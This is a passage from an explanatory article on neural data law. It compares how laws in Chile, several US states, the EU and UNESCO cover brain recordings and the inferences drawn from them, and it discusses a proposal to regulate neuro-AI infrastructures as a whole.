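The recommendations are voluntary, but the coalition calls them a first step and wants a binding code that ethics committees, funders and regulators would enforce. Newsroom America adds that some are vague and that only a small group gave feedback. For example, a company could call six months a "reasonable period" when a user could need 20 years. Access to brain data should also mean more than access to recordings, because a participant who receives a year of voltages still can't see whether someone ran a mood classifier on the data.

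### What neural data laws cover

Laws on neural data could make some of these demands legally binding. Much of the danger comes from undisclosed inferences, so it matters whether a law covers conclusions drawn from brain recordings as well as the recordings themselves.

| Law or proposal | Status | Brain recordings | Inferences from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | In force since 2021 | Covered | Probably covered |
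| Colorado | In force since August 2024 | Covered if used to identify someone | Covered if they indicate, for example, a health condition |
| California | In force since January 2025 | Covered | Covered as personal information |
| Montana | In force since October 2025 | Covered | Unclear |
| Connecticut | In force since July 2026 | Covered if from the central nervous system | Unclear, unless they concern health |
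| MIND Act (US) | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Would be studied | Would be studied |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted in November 2025, not binding | Covered | Covered |
| EU data protection law | In force since 2018 | Covered as personal data | Covered, with extra protection if they reveal health |

Chile's amendment requires the law to protect brain activity "as well as the information coming from it". That phrase is broad enough to include inferences, but the amendment leaves the details to ordinary legislation. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator who championed the amendment, had bought a headset and objected to the company keeping his recordings for research. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that the data were anonymous. The court held that research required its own specific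 consent and ordered the company to delete his data.

The ruling shows that a user who knows what a company holds can win. But the dispute was about stored recordings, so the court did not have to decide what happens to conclusions a company has already drawn from them or shared.

The US state laws differ in ways that would matter to the woman whose shopping agent estimates when she is tired. In Colorado, a company that never uses her recordings to identify her could argue that they are not "neural data". California's definition of neural data excludes information that a company infers from non-neural sources, but the state's general privacy law treats inferences used to build a profile as personal information. She could therefore ask for her tiredness scores if she knew they existed. Connecticut requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, which is stronger protection than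 a right to object later. Courts would have to decide whether a tiredness score counts as information "generated by measuring" her nervous system.

These are consumer laws, and they generally exempt clinical research data that federal rules already govern. They would do more for the buyer of a relaxation headset than for a trial participant like Arbaugh, whose protection comes mainly from research rules and the consent form he signed.

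The MIND Act would not create new rights either. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, to study neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, and to recommend how to regulate them. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

UNESCO's recommendation is broader because it asks governments to protect data that allow inferences about mental states, even when they do not come from the brain. It creates no penalties, so its effect depends on what each government does with it.

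The European Union has no separate neural data law, but its general data rules give users some protection. People can ask what personal data a company holds about them, and the EU's top court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal something sensitive, such as a person's health, must be protected as sensitive data. The ruling would probably cover a depression score but might not cover a tiredness score.

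The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. A shopping agent operates in neither place, and the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but a regulator might struggle to show that buying an unwanted sofa caused significant harm.

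Rules on neural data do almost nothing to keep an implant running. A company could obey all of them, delete a user's recordings on request, and still shut off the service she uses to speak.

### Governing the whole infrastructure

In a statement published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism in September 2026, the European Group on Ethics argued that protecting data is too narrow a goal. It proposed that policy should address "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that together collect and act on brain data. The group compared the potential of these infrastructures to that of large language models, which draw on what users write and also influence how they think.

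Feedback loops can influence users gradually even if no single use of their data looks improper. The effects also depend on political and commercial choices, such as who pays for the service and who may reuse the recordings to train another model. For these reasons, the group concludes that data protection authorities can't manage these effects alone and that policy has to work across many areas of regulation.

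In a hypothetical case, a user's implant sends her brain signals to a decoder on a rented server. The implant maker has her consent, the server company encrypts everything, and the language model comes from a supplier that never learns her name. Then the supplier retires the model, the replacement handles her speech poorly, and the implant maker can't afford to refit the decoder. Nobody has misused her data, but she can no longer hold a conversation. A medical device regulator that looked only at the implant would find nothing wrong.

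The proposal's weakness is its breadth. If responsibility is spread across the regulators of medicine, data, AI and competition, each can assume that another will act. A narrow rule, such as a ban on using neural data to time advertisements, is easier to enforce. The group does not reject such rules, since it also wants legal protection for neural data and inferences. The two approaches can be combined if one regulator tracks a product through its whole supply chain. For an implant that people speak through, that regulator could refuse approval until the maker names every outside service the decoder needs and shows who will provide and fund it if the maker or a supplier disappears.
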